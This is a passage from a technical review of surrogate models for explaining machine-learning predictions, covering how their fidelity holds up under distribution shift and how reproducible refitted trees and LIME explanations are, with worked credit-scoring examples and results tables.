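No such bound applies to the correlated features. An input with a positive $x_1$ and a negative $x_2$ had probability zero before the shift, so no finite $c$ exists. Only the exact surrogates described by Vidal and Ferry are safe against every shift. For all others, worst-case fidelity depends on which shifts one considers.

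*Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* (Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz, 2022) builds this dependence into its measures. One measure, consistency, is the probability that two inputs with the same explanation receive the same prediction. With a tree, inputs in the same leaf share an explanation. The bank's tree has a consistency of 87% on the original ten applicants and 56% in the new town. Dasgupta and colleagues conclude that users may have to reassess faithfulness in each new setting. Their example is an animal recognizer, whose explanation can reasonably leave out marsupials in North America but not in Australia.

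Reporting fidelity for each leaf (here 100%, 67% and 100%) can save some of this work, because readers can then recompute the total for a different mix of applicants, assuming that the kinds of applicants within each leaf don't change. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, describes a similar practice of computing fidelity separately for each class when the data are unbalanced. If a surrogate matches 95% of a model's approvals but only 60% of its refusals, its fidelity is 91.5% when the model refuses 10% of applicants and 81% when it refuses 40%.

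### How ROPE prepares a surrogate for unknown shifts

An analyst who already has inputs from the new population can send them to the underlying model and refit the surrogate. Lakkaraju and colleagues address the harder case in which nobody knows what the shift will be. Their method, ROPE (for "robust post hoc explanations"), chooses the surrogate with the smallest disagreement under the worst shift in a set $\Delta$:

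$$\min_{g \in \mathcal{G}} \; \max_{\delta \in \Delta} \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p}\left[\ell\big(g(x+\delta), f(x+\delta)\big)\right]$$

Here $p$ is the original distribution and $\ell$ the loss for a disagreement. A shift $\delta$ adds the same amounts to every input, for instance two years to every applicant's age. Lakkaraju and colleagues want $\Delta$ to contain shifts that change at most $s_0$ features, none by more than $\delta_{\max}$, because users typically want to know how predictions respond when a few features change. This set is hard to search, so they replace it with a convex one, in which the absolute changes sum to at most $s_0$ and none exceeds $\delta_{\max}$. The convex set contains all the sparse shifts if $\delta_{\max}$ is at most 1, but it also contains some shifts that make small changes to many features.

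Finding the worst shift for a whole population is still hard, so ROPE minimizes an upper bound:

$$\max_{\delta \in \Delta} \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\ell\big(g(x+\delta), f(x+\delta)\big)\right] \;\leq\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\max_{\delta \in \Delta} \ell\big(g(x+\delta), f(x+\delta)\big)\right]$$

The left side applies the same shift to every input. The right side gives each input the shift that hurts the surrogate most for that input, so its average cannot be lower. Researchers use the right side as the objective when training networks against small, deliberately harmful changes to individual inputs, so ROPE can use their algorithms.

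The example with correlated features shows how loose the bound can be. Both features are standard normal and identical, and one of them can shift by up to one standard deviation. The surrogate that uses $x_1$ disagrees with the model on 34% of inputs under the worst single shift applied to all inputs, and on 68% if each input can have its own shift. A surrogate that uses $x_2$ never disagrees with the model in either case, so ROPE would choose it even though both surrogates have the same ordinary fidelity.

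Because the upper bound is loose, it also covers moderate changes of the kind that motivated the method, since some inputs can move up while others move down. The original objective doesn't cover these changes, because adding the same amount to every input leaves correlations unchanged.

ROPE also gives a guarantee about the effects of single features. Suppose the outputs are numbers, the loss is the absolute difference and the right side of the bound is at most $\varepsilon$. If one feature then changes by at most $\delta_{\max}$, the resulting changes in $g$ and $f$ differ by at most $2\varepsilon$ on average. This is because the difference between the two effects is the surrogate's error after the change minus its error before it, and neither error is larger than $\varepsilon$ on average. With $\varepsilon = 0.03$, if a missed payment adds 0.20 to the probability of default in the surrogate,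 the auditor can conclude that its average effect in the model is between 0.14 and 0.26.

The guarantee weakens as $\varepsilon$ grows. In the main bail experiment below, the best surrogate disagreed with the underlying model on 18% of the inputs used for fitting. With labels coded as 0 and 1, $\varepsilon$ is therefore at least 0.18 and the permitted error at least 0.36. The guarantee would still hold if a change flipped the model's label for a third of defendants but left all the surrogate's labels the same.

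#### Fitting linear formulas and rules

For linear surrogates, ROPE repeats two steps. It first finds the shift to an input that most increases a linear approximation of the loss. This is a linear program, solved by moving the features with the steepest gradients by $\delta_{\max}$ until the total shift reaches its limit. ROPE then adjusts the surrogate's coefficients to reduce the loss at the shifted input.

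If the underlying model returns only labels, its output is constant almost everywhere, so the gradient comes from the surrogate alone. The search then changes the features with the largest coefficients. This is reasonable because if the surrogate relies on a feature the model ignores, changing that feature will change the surrogate's output but not the model's. However, the search can miss a feature that the model uses and the surrogate leaves out.

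Rules have no gradient, so ROPE draws random shifts and counts a rule as wrong about an input if the model's label differs from the rule's at any of the shifted copies. It checks that the rule applies to the original input, but not that it applies to the shifted copies. For example, the rule "debt above 40% of income means default" applies to an applicant at 41%. If a shift moves her to 39%, where the model predicts repayment, ROPE counts this against the rule, although the rule no longer applies to her. ROPE thus penalizes rules for following the model's boundary exactly.

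Lakkaraju and colleagues accept this simplification because it makes the objective submodular, meaning that a new rule adds less as the rule set grows. An approximate search is then guaranteed to reach at least about a quarter of the best possible value. The guarantee applies only after adding a constant that keeps the objective from going negative, so it provides little information about the fidelity of the resulting rules.

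### The experiments on bail, school and health records

Lakkaraju and colleagues used three datasets that each contain two populations: 31,000 defendants released on bail by courts in two states, 19,000 students from two school districts, and 22,000 patients from two California counties. They fitted each surrogate on one population and measured its label fidelity on both. The underlying model in the main experiment was a five-layer neural network.

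They ran ROPE in four versions. Two produce a single surrogate for all inputs, either a logistic regression or a set of rules. The other two, the "multi" versions, first divide the data into $K$ clusters and fit one surrogate to each. They compared ROPE with LIME, SHAP (which divides each prediction among the features using a rule from game theory) and MUSE (which produces global rule sets). For LIME and SHAP, they selected $K$ representative inputs and applied the nearest one's explanation to each new input. Each cell in the table gives fidelity before and after the shift, with the percentage drop in brackets.

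| Method | Bail | School | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.79 → 0.64 (19.0%) | 0.68 → 0.57 (16.2%) | 0.81 → 0.69 (14.8%) |
| SHAP | 0.76 → 0.66 (13.2%) | 0.67 → 0.59 (11.9%) | 0.83 → 0.68 (18.1%) |
| MUSE | 0.75 → 0.59 (21.3%) | 0.66 → 0.51 (22.7%) | 0.79 → 0.61 (22.8%) |
| ROPE logistic | 0.61 → 0.59 (3.3%) | 0.57 → 0.57 (0.0%) | 0.70 → 0.68 (2.9%) |
| ROPE rules | 0.64 → 0.61 (4.7%) | 0.65 → 0.63 (3.1%) | 0.73 → 0.69 (5.5%) |
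| ROPE logistic, multi | 0.79 → 0.74 (6.3%) | 0.70 → 0.69 (1.4%) | 0.82 → 0.76 (7.3%) |
| ROPE rules, multi | 0.82 → 0.77 (6.1%) | 0.73 → 0.71 (2.7%) | 0.84 → 0.78 (7.1%) |

Lakkaraju and colleagues treat a smaller percentage drop in fidelity as greater robustness. By that measure, the single logistic regression is the most robust surrogate on all three datasets. On the bail data, its fidelity drops by 3.28%, compared with 18.99% for LIME. But its fidelity in the second state is 0.59 and LIME's is 0.64, so LIME is the better choice for explaining the network's decisions there. The regression's fidelity had little room to fall because it was already low in the first state. Random predictions would have a fidelity of about 0.5 in both states and therefore a drop of zero.

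This also happens on other datasets. The appendix repeats the experiment with gradient boosted trees, a random forest and a support vector machine (a classifier that separates classes by as wide a margin as it can). Across the four models and three datasets, the single ROPE regression ends below LIME in eight cases, level with it in one and above it in three, all with the support vector machine. Its percentage drop is smaller than LIME's in all twelve. One regression is also much easier to read than $K$ of them.

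The multi versions of ROPE have the same number of parts as LIME's explanations, but their fidelity drops less and ends higher. For the multi logistic regressions, this is true in all twelve cases. In the main experiment, however, their fidelity drops more than the single regression's on every dataset, and ranking the four versions of ROPE by percentage drop would put the least faithful one first.

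DFKI's catalogue includes a closely related measure, citing Lakkaraju and colleagues: the difference between a surrogate's fidelity on original and on perturbed inputs. This measure and the $\gamma$ of Dhurandhar and colleagues have the same weakness, because none of these measures shows the resulting level of fidelity. *A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI* (2026) does better by computing both robustness and fidelity on the same data and model, but then merges them into one "Trust Score". Keeping the two fidelities separate is more useful for choosing between LIME and the single ROPE regression.

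### Does robustness cost fidelity here?

Lakkaraju and colleagues conclude that ROPE improves robustness "without sacrificing" fidelity on the original data. Their figures show only that the multi versions are about as faithful as other methods before the shift, or more so. Measuring how much fidelity, if any, ROPE loses by being robust would require comparing it with a version of ROPE fitted to the same clusters without any shifts, a comparison they don't report.

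Within a given family, the surrogate that minimizes disagreement on the original data has by definition the highest fidelity there. A surrogate chosen for the worst case will have lower fidelity on that data unless the same surrogate is best for both purposes. The worst-case objective therefore can't explain why ROPE's multi rules have higher fidelity than LIME on the bail data before the shift (0.82 versus 0.79). That advantage may come from fitting surrogates to clusters of real data instead of artificial inputs, or from using rules. The same differences could also explain part of ROPE's advantage after the shift.

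Lakkaraju and colleagues do not report the fidelity of a surrogate refitted on the second population, although they had the data to do this. Without that figure, a fall from 0.79 to 0.64 could mean that LIME's explanations no longer fit, or that the network is harder to imitate there. They also do not report the fidelity of a surrogate that always returns the more common label, which may be 0.59 or higher on a two-label task.

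### Tests of structure, stability and the size of the shift

Fidelity alone doesn't show whether a surrogate uses the right features, so Lakkaraju and colleagues tested surrogates against models whose coefficients they knew. They trained a logistic regression on one population, treated it as the underlying model and fitted surrogates to it with data from the other. On the bail data, the distance between the surrogate's coefficients and the true ones was 2.69 for the single ROPE regression, 4.28 for SHAP and 4.37 for LIME. When the underlying model was a collection of regressions, one for each cluster, the distance was only slightly smaller for the single ROPE regression (4.73) than for SHAP (4.96), but it was 2.93 for the multi version of ROPE.

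When the test was repeated with rule sets, ROPE's single rule set shared on average 6.23 rules and 15.87 features with the underlying model, against 4.39 and 11.81 for MUSE. These results bear more directly on the concern about correlated features than anything in the fidelity table. However, the underlying models were simple enough to be surrogates themselves, and a neural network has no list of true rules to compare with.

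To test stability, Lakkaraju and colleagues added a little random noise to 5,000 artificial inputs, refitted each surrogate and compared it with the original. ROPE's refitted surrogates were 18% to 21% more similar to their originals than those of the other methods. They give only this relative figure, so it is unclear how much any of the surrogates changed.

They also varied the size of the shift on artificial data by changing the correlations between features, the feature means or the feature variances. They used 2 to 10 features and 100 runs for each setting. When the correlations changed, ROPE lost less than 10% of its fidelity. MUSE lost the most, followed closely by LIME and SHAP. When the means changed, the losses for LIME and SHAP were closer to ROPE's. The labels were random, so the network had no real pattern to learn. A surrogate for a network that has memorized noise may behave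 quite differently from one for a working credit model.

### LIME's artificial inputs are a shifted distribution too

LIME and SHAP lost less fidelity than MUSE in all three populations. Lakkaraju and colleagues attribute this to LIME and SHAP using perturbed inputs, while MUSE relies entirely on the training data. Perturbation may help by separating the effects of correlated features. *Which LIME should I trust?* (2025) describes how, for tabular data, LIME keeps each feature or replaces it with a reference value or a value drawn from a suitable distribution. If LIME replaces $x_1$ and keeps $x_2$, the two features no longer vary together, so LIME can detect that the model responds only to $x_2$.

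The disadvantage is that the surrogate then describes the model on a population that may not exist. LIME and SHAP both query the model at inputs that need not resemble real data, as *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) notes. The model may behave differently on such inputs than on real ones, so a fidelity score computed on them may not hold for real data.

Rahnama and Boström (2019), in *A study of data and label shift in the LIME framework*, took 717 test posts from the newsgroup data that Ribeiro and colleagues had used and compared LIME's variants of each post with the most similar posts in the training data. When they used 20 similar posts, a statistical test detected a difference for every test post. A test on the underlying model's outputs for the two sets detected a difference for 72% of the test posts with 20 similar posts and for nearly all with 100. In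 a second experiment, on photographs, both tests detected a difference for every image.

The difference between the texts is unsurprising, because LIME creates its variants by deleting words from the original post, while a neighbouring post has words of its own. The difference in the model's outputs matters more, because LIME fits its surrogate to them. Rahnama and Boström also describe the surrogates' fidelity as not much better than random, but they found that larger mismatches went with lower fidelity only in some cases. They therefore show more convincingly that the mismatch exists than that it lowers fidelity.

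They suggest drawing real training examples from the neighbourhood instead. The inputs would then be realistic, but the original problem would return, because an analyst can't tell from real examples which of the perfectly correlated features the model uses. The choice between realistic inputs and inputs that separate the features depends on the question. Real inputs are enough to predict the model's decisions on next month's applicants, but finding out whether the model uses postcodes requires some applicants whose postcodes don't match their incomes. *ABLE* (2025) lists several newer variants of LIME designed to improve the sampling, including GLIME, CALIME and USLIME.

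Another approach keeps the artificial inputs and changes the model that receives them. *Robust Surrogate Modeling for Explainable Graph Neural Networks* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2025) applies it to networks that classify graphs, such as molecules. Common explanation methods lower the weights of a graph's connections to find out which ones matter, but the network was trained only on graphs whose connections are fully present or absent. In one of the paper's tests, a network classified graphs accurately only when all the weights were close to 1. It misclassified an example after the weights of the important connections had fallen to 0.9 and the others to 0.3, even though the weights still distinguished the important connections from the rest.

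Their method, STORE, trains a second network on the original graphs and graphs with faded connections, and explains that network instead. The second network learns from the true labels rather than the first network's outputs, so nothing in the training forces the two to agree. Chen and colleagues prove that the two networks share an explanation if both are close to the best possible accuracy and each input has a unique, stable explanation. The proof therefore gives little assurance that the explanation applies to a model that makes serious mistakes, which is the kind an auditor most needs to understand.

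Poor image quality can also change a local surrogate. Hepburn and Santos-Rodriguez (2021), in *Explainers in the Wild*, compared LIME explanations for clear photographs with those for blurred, noisy or compressed copies. They kept only pairs for which the network's top two classes were the same, and the explanations still differed. The average distance between explanations was 1,181 with LIME's usual weighting and 739 when they weighted LIME's artificial images by a measure of how similar two pictures look to people. They did not measure fidelity, and the distance would also shrink if the new weighting made all the coefficients smaller.

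### Newer tests on changing data

ROPE's experiments date from 2020 and use small models. More recent work confirms that an explanation's fidelity can change while the underlying model stays fixed, though little of it tests surrogates directly. In the clearest exception, Eshbaugh's housing experiment, a linear surrogate lost more than half its fidelity in the lowest income group. *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift* (2026) also reports a fidelity gap that widens as the shift becomes more severe, in this case for simplified versions of a network's internal activations.

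Ozechi (2026), in *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?*, followed a fraud detector through four successive periods of card transactions. The detector was an isolation forest, an ensemble of random trees that flags transactions that are easy to separate from the rest. Depending on the period, 54% to 70% of the 376 features had shifted in distribution, but Ozechi found no sign that the features' relationship to fraud had changed. The explanations were feature rankings, not surrogate models. To test them, Ozechi replaced the five highest-ranked features with typical values and measured how much the detector's score moved. The average movement fell from 3.49% in the first period to 3.17% in the last, a relative decline of 9.1%. The rankings remained similar between periods, with correlations of 0.81 to 0.83.

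Ozechi interprets the decline as a loss of fidelity under drift, but one of the study's own comparisons casts doubt on this. A detector trained only on the last period also scored lower on that period (2.89%) than on the first (3.06%). Scores for the later transactions may respond less to the replacement, however good the ranking is. The study also covers only one dataset and one type of detector.

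Surrogates can also help explain the shift itself. When a model's average prediction rises from one population to the next, *ShapShift* (2026) fits a decision tree to the model and attributes the rise to changes in particular subgroups. Trees grown for fidelity alone, as is usual, often left too much of the change unexplained to be useful. The bank's tree has this problem. If all the applicants in a new town resemble number 7, the model's average output rises from 0.5 to 0.8. The tree puts them in the group with an average of 0.6, so it accounts for only a third of the rise, even though it gives each of them the same label as the model. *ShapShift* therefore grows its trees to reduce the unexplained part directly. This helped at every tree size, moderately on a credit dataset and a great deal on a diabetes dataset. Unlike ROPE, *ShapShift* requires data from both populations.

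## Whether refitting gives the same surrogate

Refitting can produce a different surrogate even with the same underlying model, population and settings, because most fitting methods draw artificial inputs at random. Redrawing these inputs is a milder change than the noise Lakkaraju and colleagues added to the data to test ROPE's stability.

How much a different result matters depends on the surrogate's purpose. Zhou, Zhou and Hooker (2018), in *Approximation Trees*, point out that a tree that replaces the underlying model explains its own decisions correctly, even if its shape is partly due to chance. But if the model still makes the decisions and people read the tree to understand the model, they need rules that a second sample would reproduce.

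### Why trees change shape

A standard tree learner is greedy, meaning that at each node it scores every possible question, keeps the best one and does not revise that choice later. A common score is the Gini index, the chance that two cases picked at random from a group have different outcomes. If the average predicted probability of default in a group is $p$, the index is $2p(1-p)$. For each question, the learner averages the index over the two groups the question creates, weighted by their size, and it keeps the question with the lowest average.

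The underlying model's outputs for the bank's ten applicants have a mean of 0.5, so the index starts at 0.50. Splitting the applicants by debt gives a group of four with a mean of 0.2 and a group of six with a mean of 0.7, and the index falls to $0.4 \times 0.32 + 0.6 \times 0.42 = 0.38$.

Suppose the analyst draws 1,000 artificial applicants, and debt scores 0.380 while income scores 0.382. Another 1,000 could easily reverse the order, and the new tree would begin with income. Its two groups would contain different applicants, so the best questions further down would probably change too. A new sample usually changes a linear formula's coefficients only slightly, but a tree uses only one question at each split, so a small change in the scores can replace that question with another.

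Near-ties are common when several features carry the same information. One dataset used in several of the studies below describes cell nuclei from breast tissue by their radius, perimeter and area, among other measurements. For a roughly round nucleus, any one of these three determines the other two. A tree can split on any of them and sort the patients in almost the same way, so its fidelity hardly depends on the choice. Fidelity scores therefore differ least between trees in the cases where the same tree is hardest to reproduce.

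### How approximation trees choose a sample size

When two candidate questions for a split score almost equally, more pseudo-data can show which is better. TREPAN uses the same minimum of 1,000 examples for every question, whereas approximation trees use more examples when the candidates' scores are closer.

Zhou, Zhou and Hooker create pseudo-data by adding a little random noise to each number in real records and, with a small probability, switching each category to a neighbouring one. Further down the tree, they start only from the real records that reach the node and check that the new inputs reach it too. They also fix the list of candidate questions in advance, using thresholds halfway between neighbouring values in the real records, so the list doesn't depend on the random draw.

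Let $\hat{D}$ be the gap between the Gini scores of the best question and a rival, measured on $n$ artificial inputs. Both scores are built from averages, so by the central limit theorem $\hat{D}$ is approximately normal around the true gap, with a variance of $s^2/n$ that one can estimate from the same inputs. A second sample of the same size would give a gap $\hat{D}^*$ with its own independent error. The difference between the two gaps has twice the variance, which leads to a prediction for the second sample:

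$$\hat{D}^* \sim N\left(\hat{D}, \; \frac{2s^2}{n}\right)$$

The second sample would choose the rival if $\hat{D}^*$ were negative. The estimated probability of this is $p = 1 - \Phi(z)$, where $\Phi$ is the normal distribution function and

$$z = \frac{\sqrt{n}\,\hat{D}}{\sqrt{2}\,s}$$

The algorithm accepts the question if $p$ is below a chosen risk $\alpha$, or equivalently if $z$ exceeds a critical value $Z_\alpha$, which is 1.645 for a risk of 5%. Otherwise, it enlarges the sample. Since $z$ grows with the square root of $n$, the required size is

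$$n' = n \left(\frac{Z_\alpha}{z}\right)^2$$

In the bank example, the gap is 0.002. If its standard error across samples, $\sqrt{2}\,s/\sqrt{n}$, is 0.004, then $z$ is 0.5 and the chance that income scores higher on a new sample is 31%. To reduce this to 5%, the analyst needs $1{,}000 \times (1.645/0.5)^2 \approx 10{,}800$ applicants. With a gap half as large, she would need about 43,300. The rule assumes the measured gap is the true one, so the algorithm has to repeat the test on the larger sample and may have to enlarge it several times.

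A node usually has many candidate questions. The algorithm compares the best with each of the others, adds up the probabilities and requires the total to be below $\alpha$. It drops candidates that are far behind, because they would only inflate the total. If two questions are exactly tied, no sample is large enough, so the user caps the sample size. At the cap, the algorithm takes whichever question is ahead.

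The 5% risk applies to each question separately. A tree with six layers, including the leaves, can contain 31 questions. If each had an independent 95% chance of recurring, the whole tree would recur only about 20% of the time ($0.95^{31} \approx 0.2$). In practice the risk per question is below 5%, because the test adds up probabilities without accounting for the overlap between candidates.

### Equal fidelity, different trees

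Zhou and colleagues first tried the method on simulated data with five features. They trained a random forest of 100 trees on 1,000 points. They then approximated the same forest with a five-layer tree 100 times at each of three caps on the pseudo-data per node (10,000, 100,000 and a million points). The approximation trees agreed with the forest on 95% of new inputs on average. Raising the cap did not significantly change this figure, but it greatly affected the trees' structure, and all 100 runs produced the same tree only at the cap of a million. This was an easy case because the function behind the data was itself almost a tree.

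An analyst who chose the sample size by monitoring fidelity would have stopped at 10,000 points or fewer, because another 990,000 would not have visibly improved it. However, those extra points determined which rules appeared in the surrogate.

The method also worked on an 88-question screening questionnaire for severe depression, answered by 836 people. The surrogate tree uses at most five questions per person and matches the forest's diagnosis in 90% of cases. The same tree appeared in 86 of 100 runs, though some of its splits still needed the maximum of 500,000 artificial respondents.

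The appendix compares this adaptive method with a simpler one that draws one sample nine times the size of the training set and uses it for the whole tree. In the table, "distinct" is the number of different trees in 100 runs, and "commonest" is the number of runs that produced the most common tree. Two trees count as the same only if they use the same features and thresholds throughout.

| Dataset | Fixed sample: distinct | Fixed sample: commonest | Adaptive: distinct | Adaptive: commonest |
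|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depression | 100 | 1 | 6 | 86 |
| Breast cancer | 99 | 2 | 6 | 69 |
| Cars | 70 | 7 | 41 | 13 |
| Climate model | 100 | 1 | 4 | 86 |
| Abalone | 93 | 4 | 14 | 26 |
| Cardiotocography | 100 | 1 | 9 | 68 |
| Red wine | 100 | 1 | 26 | 18 |
| White wine | 100 | 1 | 25 | 30 |

With the fixed sample, nearly every run produced a tree that no other run did. Yet both kinds of tree agreed with the forest on roughly 80% of inputs or more, and Zhou and colleagues found no significant difference between them. The adaptive method used far more data, up to 500,000 inputs for each node, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from adapting the sample size rather than from the extra data. Even with the adaptive method, most runs on the car and wine data produced a tree other than the most common one.

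In their last example, Zhou and colleagues trained a forest to predict reoffending from the records of 7,214 defendants in Florida, then built a tree that people could inspect for racial bias. A question about race appears at the fourth level, in a branch that 918 of the defendants reach. Its p-value of 0.015 comes from a test of whether the forest's predictions within the branch vary by more than the noise in its training data would produce. It doesn't show that a tree built from a second sample would include a question about race there. Zhou and colleagues don't report how often this tree recurred, which an auditor would need to know before concluding much from the question's presence or absence.

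### Testing whole surrogates instead of single splits

The test for approximation trees works only for surrogates that grow one split at a time. *A Generic Approach for Reproducible Model Distillation* (Zhou, Xu and Hooker, 2022) extends the idea to other kinds of surrogate by comparing finished models.

For trees, the procedure works like this:

1. Fit 100 candidate trees, each to its own set of pseudo-data.
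2. Group the candidates that use the same features in the same positions, ignoring the exact thresholds.
3. Score all candidates on a common sample by their average loss against the underlying model, and keep the best one from each group.
4. Estimate the probability that a new sample would prefer a different group, using the same normal approximation as before, with average losses in place of Gini scores.
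5. If the total probability is above $\alpha$, enlarge the sample and start again with new candidates.

Zhou and colleagues applied this to random forests for the breast cancer data and a set of mammography records. Besides trees, they used falling rule lists, which are if-then rules in order of decreasing risk, and symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula. They ran each method 100 times with 1,000 artificial inputs and 100 times with as many as the test required, up to 100,000. The table gives the share of runs that produced the most common structure.

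| Surrogate | Mammography, 1,000 inputs | Mammography, with test | Breast cancer, 1,000 inputs | Breast cancer, with test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 44% | 100% | 11% | 94% |
| Falling rule list | 21% | 94% | 33% | 100% |
| Formula | 66% | 83% | 48% | 95% |

The most common structure also changed for the mammography rule lists. With 1,000 inputs, the most common list, at 21% of runs, began with a rule on ill-defined margins in patients aged 60 or over. With the test, that list appeared in only 1% of runs. The most common list with the test had the same three rules but put irregular shape first. It had ranked third with 1,000 inputs, at 19%. Repeating a small-sample fit many times and keeping the most frequent result is therefore unreliable.

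The paper also quantifies a limit of the method, which needs more data when the candidates' losses are closer. Let $\eta$ be the smallest gap in average loss between any two candidates, divided by the standard deviation of the difference in their losses on a single input. For large $n$, the bound on the probability that the test requires more data shrinks like $e^{-n\eta^2/2}$, so the sample size needed grows like $1/\eta^2$. Deeper trees give more candidates and smaller gaps. With trees of depth 7 on the breast cancer data, the test seemed to add no stability within the cap.

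Zhou and colleagues also ran approximation trees under their own settings. The most common tree appeared in 80% of runs on the mammography data but only 14% on the breast cancer data, where the 2018 paper reported 69%. Zhou and colleagues suspect that choosing questions one after another makes the overall risk harder to control. But they capped inputs at 100,000 per node instead of 500,000 and generated the pseudo-data differently, so the 14% and 69% aren't directly comparable.

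How inputs are drawn also affects stability. When Zhou and colleagues drew each feature independently, ignoring correlations, trees of depth 3 became more reproducible. Independent draws cover more of the input space and make it easier to distinguish between candidate splits. However, as with TREPAN, some of these inputs may be unrealistic, so a split may be chosen for its performance on cases that don't matter to the reader.

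### Local surrogates

LIME draws new artificial inputs every time it explains a prediction, so two explanations of the same decision can differ. *S-LIME* (Zhou, Hooker and Wang, 2021) ran LIME 100 times on one patient from the breast cancer data, with 1,000 artificial inputs per run. Each run reported five features, but only three features appeared in every run.

S-LIME applies the test for approximation trees to LIME's feature selection. The lasso adds features one at a time, always choosing the feature most correlated with the part of the model's output that the surrogate doesn't yet explain. S-LIME compares the two leading features at each step and estimates the probability that a new sample would reverse their order. If that probability is too high, it enlarges the sample by the same rule, $n' = n(Z_\alpha/z)^2$, and starts again.

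Zhou and colleagues measure stability with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of features that two explanations share by the number that appear in either. They compute it for the first feature, the first two and so on, and average it over all pairs of 20 runs. The table gives the results for the breast cancer patient and a second patient. A recurrent neural network had predicted the second patient's risk of sepsis from 24 hourly readings of 25 variables.

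| Features compared | Breast cancer, LIME | Breast cancer, S-LIME | Sepsis, LIME | Sepsis, S-LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.61 | 1.00 | 0.37 | 1.00 |
| First two | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.29 | 1.00 |
| First three | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| First four | 0.66 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.89 |
| First five | 0.59 | 0.85 | 0.26 | 1.00 |

In the breast cancer case, LIME always ranked the same two features highest, but their order varied. An index of 0.61 would result if one came first in 15 runs and the other in 5. In the sepsis case, with 600 values to choose from, two runs of LIME typically shared only about two of their five features. S-LIME removed most of this variation by using up to 100,000 artificial inputs.

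Zhou and colleagues warn that a linear formula with a few features may not suit a recurrent network at all, and they report no fidelity for either method. Their test on a known function doesn't measure accuracy either. At the chosen point, the function's slope is about 10.9 for the first feature and 11.3 for the second, yet they list the first as more important, which appears to be a slip. S-LIME scored 1.00 at every position, but it would have scored the same with these two features in either order, as long as every run gave the same order.

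#### Why LIME converges slowly

More inputs help LIME only if they carry weight in the fit. *GLIME* (Tan, Tian and Li, 2023) shows that almost none do with the default settings for images. LIME divides a photograph into regions and, for each input, blanks out a random subset, half of them on average. An image with $k$ blank regions gets a weight of $e^{-k/\sigma^2}$. At the default $\sigma = 0.25$, one blank region reduces the weight to about $10^{-7}$, and ten reduce it to about $10^{-70}$. With 20 regions, only about 2 in 100,000 random images have at most one blank. The fit's penalty on large coefficients then outweighs the data and pushes all the coefficients towards zero.

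GLIME-Binomial, one of the methods that Tan, Tian and Li propose, builds the weights into the sampling. It draws images with few blank regions more often and then counts all images equally. With unlimited samples, it gives the same explanation as LIME. The paper derives how many samples are enough to bring each method within a distance $\varepsilon$ of that limit with probability $1-\delta$, for $d$ regions and up to a constant factor:

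$$\text{LIME:} \quad \varepsilon^{-2}\, d^9\, 2^{8d}\, e^{8/\sigma^2} \log(4d/\delta)$$

$$\text{GLIME-Binomial:} \quad \varepsilon^{-2}\, d^5\, e^{4/\sigma^2} \log(4d/\delta)$$

The first bound grows exponentially with the number of regions, while the second grows only polynomially. Tan and colleagues conclude that LIME needs exponentially more samples, but the theorem shows only that the larger number is sufficient, and a sharper proof might reduce it. Both bounds are also much larger than the sample sizes needed in practice. At $\sigma = 0.25$, the factor $e^{4/\sigma^2}$ alone is about $6 \times 10^{27}$, whereas GLIME's explanations stabilized after 200 to 400 samples in the experiments.

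Those experiments used 100 photographs and ten random seeds. At the default width, the 20 most important regions in LIME's explanations had a Jaccard index of about 0.4 across seeds, even with more than 2,000 samples. LIME's R-squared was close to zero because its surrogates had coefficients near zero and so predicted almost the same value everywhere. In these experiments, GLIME's explanations were more stable than LIME's and also had higher fidelity.

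GLIME-Binomial's stability at the default width may be less impressive than it looks. The paper's formula blanks each region with probability $1/(1+e^{1/\sigma^2})$, which is about one in nine million at $\sigma = 0.25$. With 20 regions, only about one image in 440,000 would differ from the original photograph, so all 400 samples in a run would almost certainly be identical. The fit would then give every region the same coefficient in every run. If the experiment followed the formula exactly, these explanations were stable because they carried no information about the regions. The results at larger widths are better evidence. At $\sigma = 1$, the formula blanks 27% of regions, and GLIME-Binomial still needed fewer samples than LIME for the same stability. GLIME-Gauss, a version that adds random noise to the image instead of blanking regions, doesn't have this problem.

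### Measuring how similar two surrogates are

Counting identical structures is the strictest measure of structural stability, and it does not distinguish small differences from large ones. With 1,000 inputs, the two most common trees for the mammography data appeared in 44% and 20% of runs. They share the first six of their seven questions and differ only in the age group used in the last, so a reader would learn nearly the same thing from both. The comparison in the 2022 study ignores thresholds, however, so two trees count as identical even if one splits at an income of 20,000 and the other at 60,000.

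The Rand index compares the groups that two trees create instead of their questions. For every pair of inputs, one checks whether both trees put the two in the same leaf or both put them in different leaves. The index is the share of pairs for which the trees agree in this sense:

$$\text{Rand} = \frac{\text{pairs together in both trees} + \text{pairs apart in both trees}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

The bank's tree divides its ten applicants into three groups: 1 to 4, 5 to 7 and 8 to 10. If a refitted tree moves applicant 7 into the last group, 5 of the 45 pairs change, because applicant 7 is no longer with 5 and 6 and is now with 8, 9 and 10. The Rand index is then $40/45 \approx 0.89$. If another refitted tree splits first on income instead of debt but produces the original three groups, the index is 1 despite the different first split.

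When trees have many leaves, the Rand index is high by chance, because any tree separates most pairs. Two random divisions into 32 equal groups agree on about 94% of pairs. The adjusted Rand index corrects for this by setting the expected value for random groupings to 0. None of the tree studies above reports either version, so it is unclear whether the 100 distinct trees for the depression questionnaire grouped people in 100 different ways or all in nearly the same way.

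For linear surrogates, the Jaccard index compares the sets of selected features. The coefficients themselves are usually compared by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of coefficients are proportional. The two measures can give very different results. If one run assigns three features the coefficients 10, 1 and 0, and another assigns them 10, 0 and 1, the cosine similarity is 0.99 because the large coefficient dominates, but the Jaccard index for the top two features is only 0.33. Even a high Jaccard index can reflect frequent disagreement. S-LIME's 0.85 in the table above means that about 45% of pairs of runs disagreed about one of the five features.

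The choice should depend on what the auditor wants to claim. She needs stable groups to claim that the bank's model treats two kinds of applicant alike. If she wants to claim that the model relies on income, she needs stable questions. A high Rand index doesn't show that the questions are stable, because surrogates that use different but correlated features can produce the same groups.

### Reproducible but unfaithful

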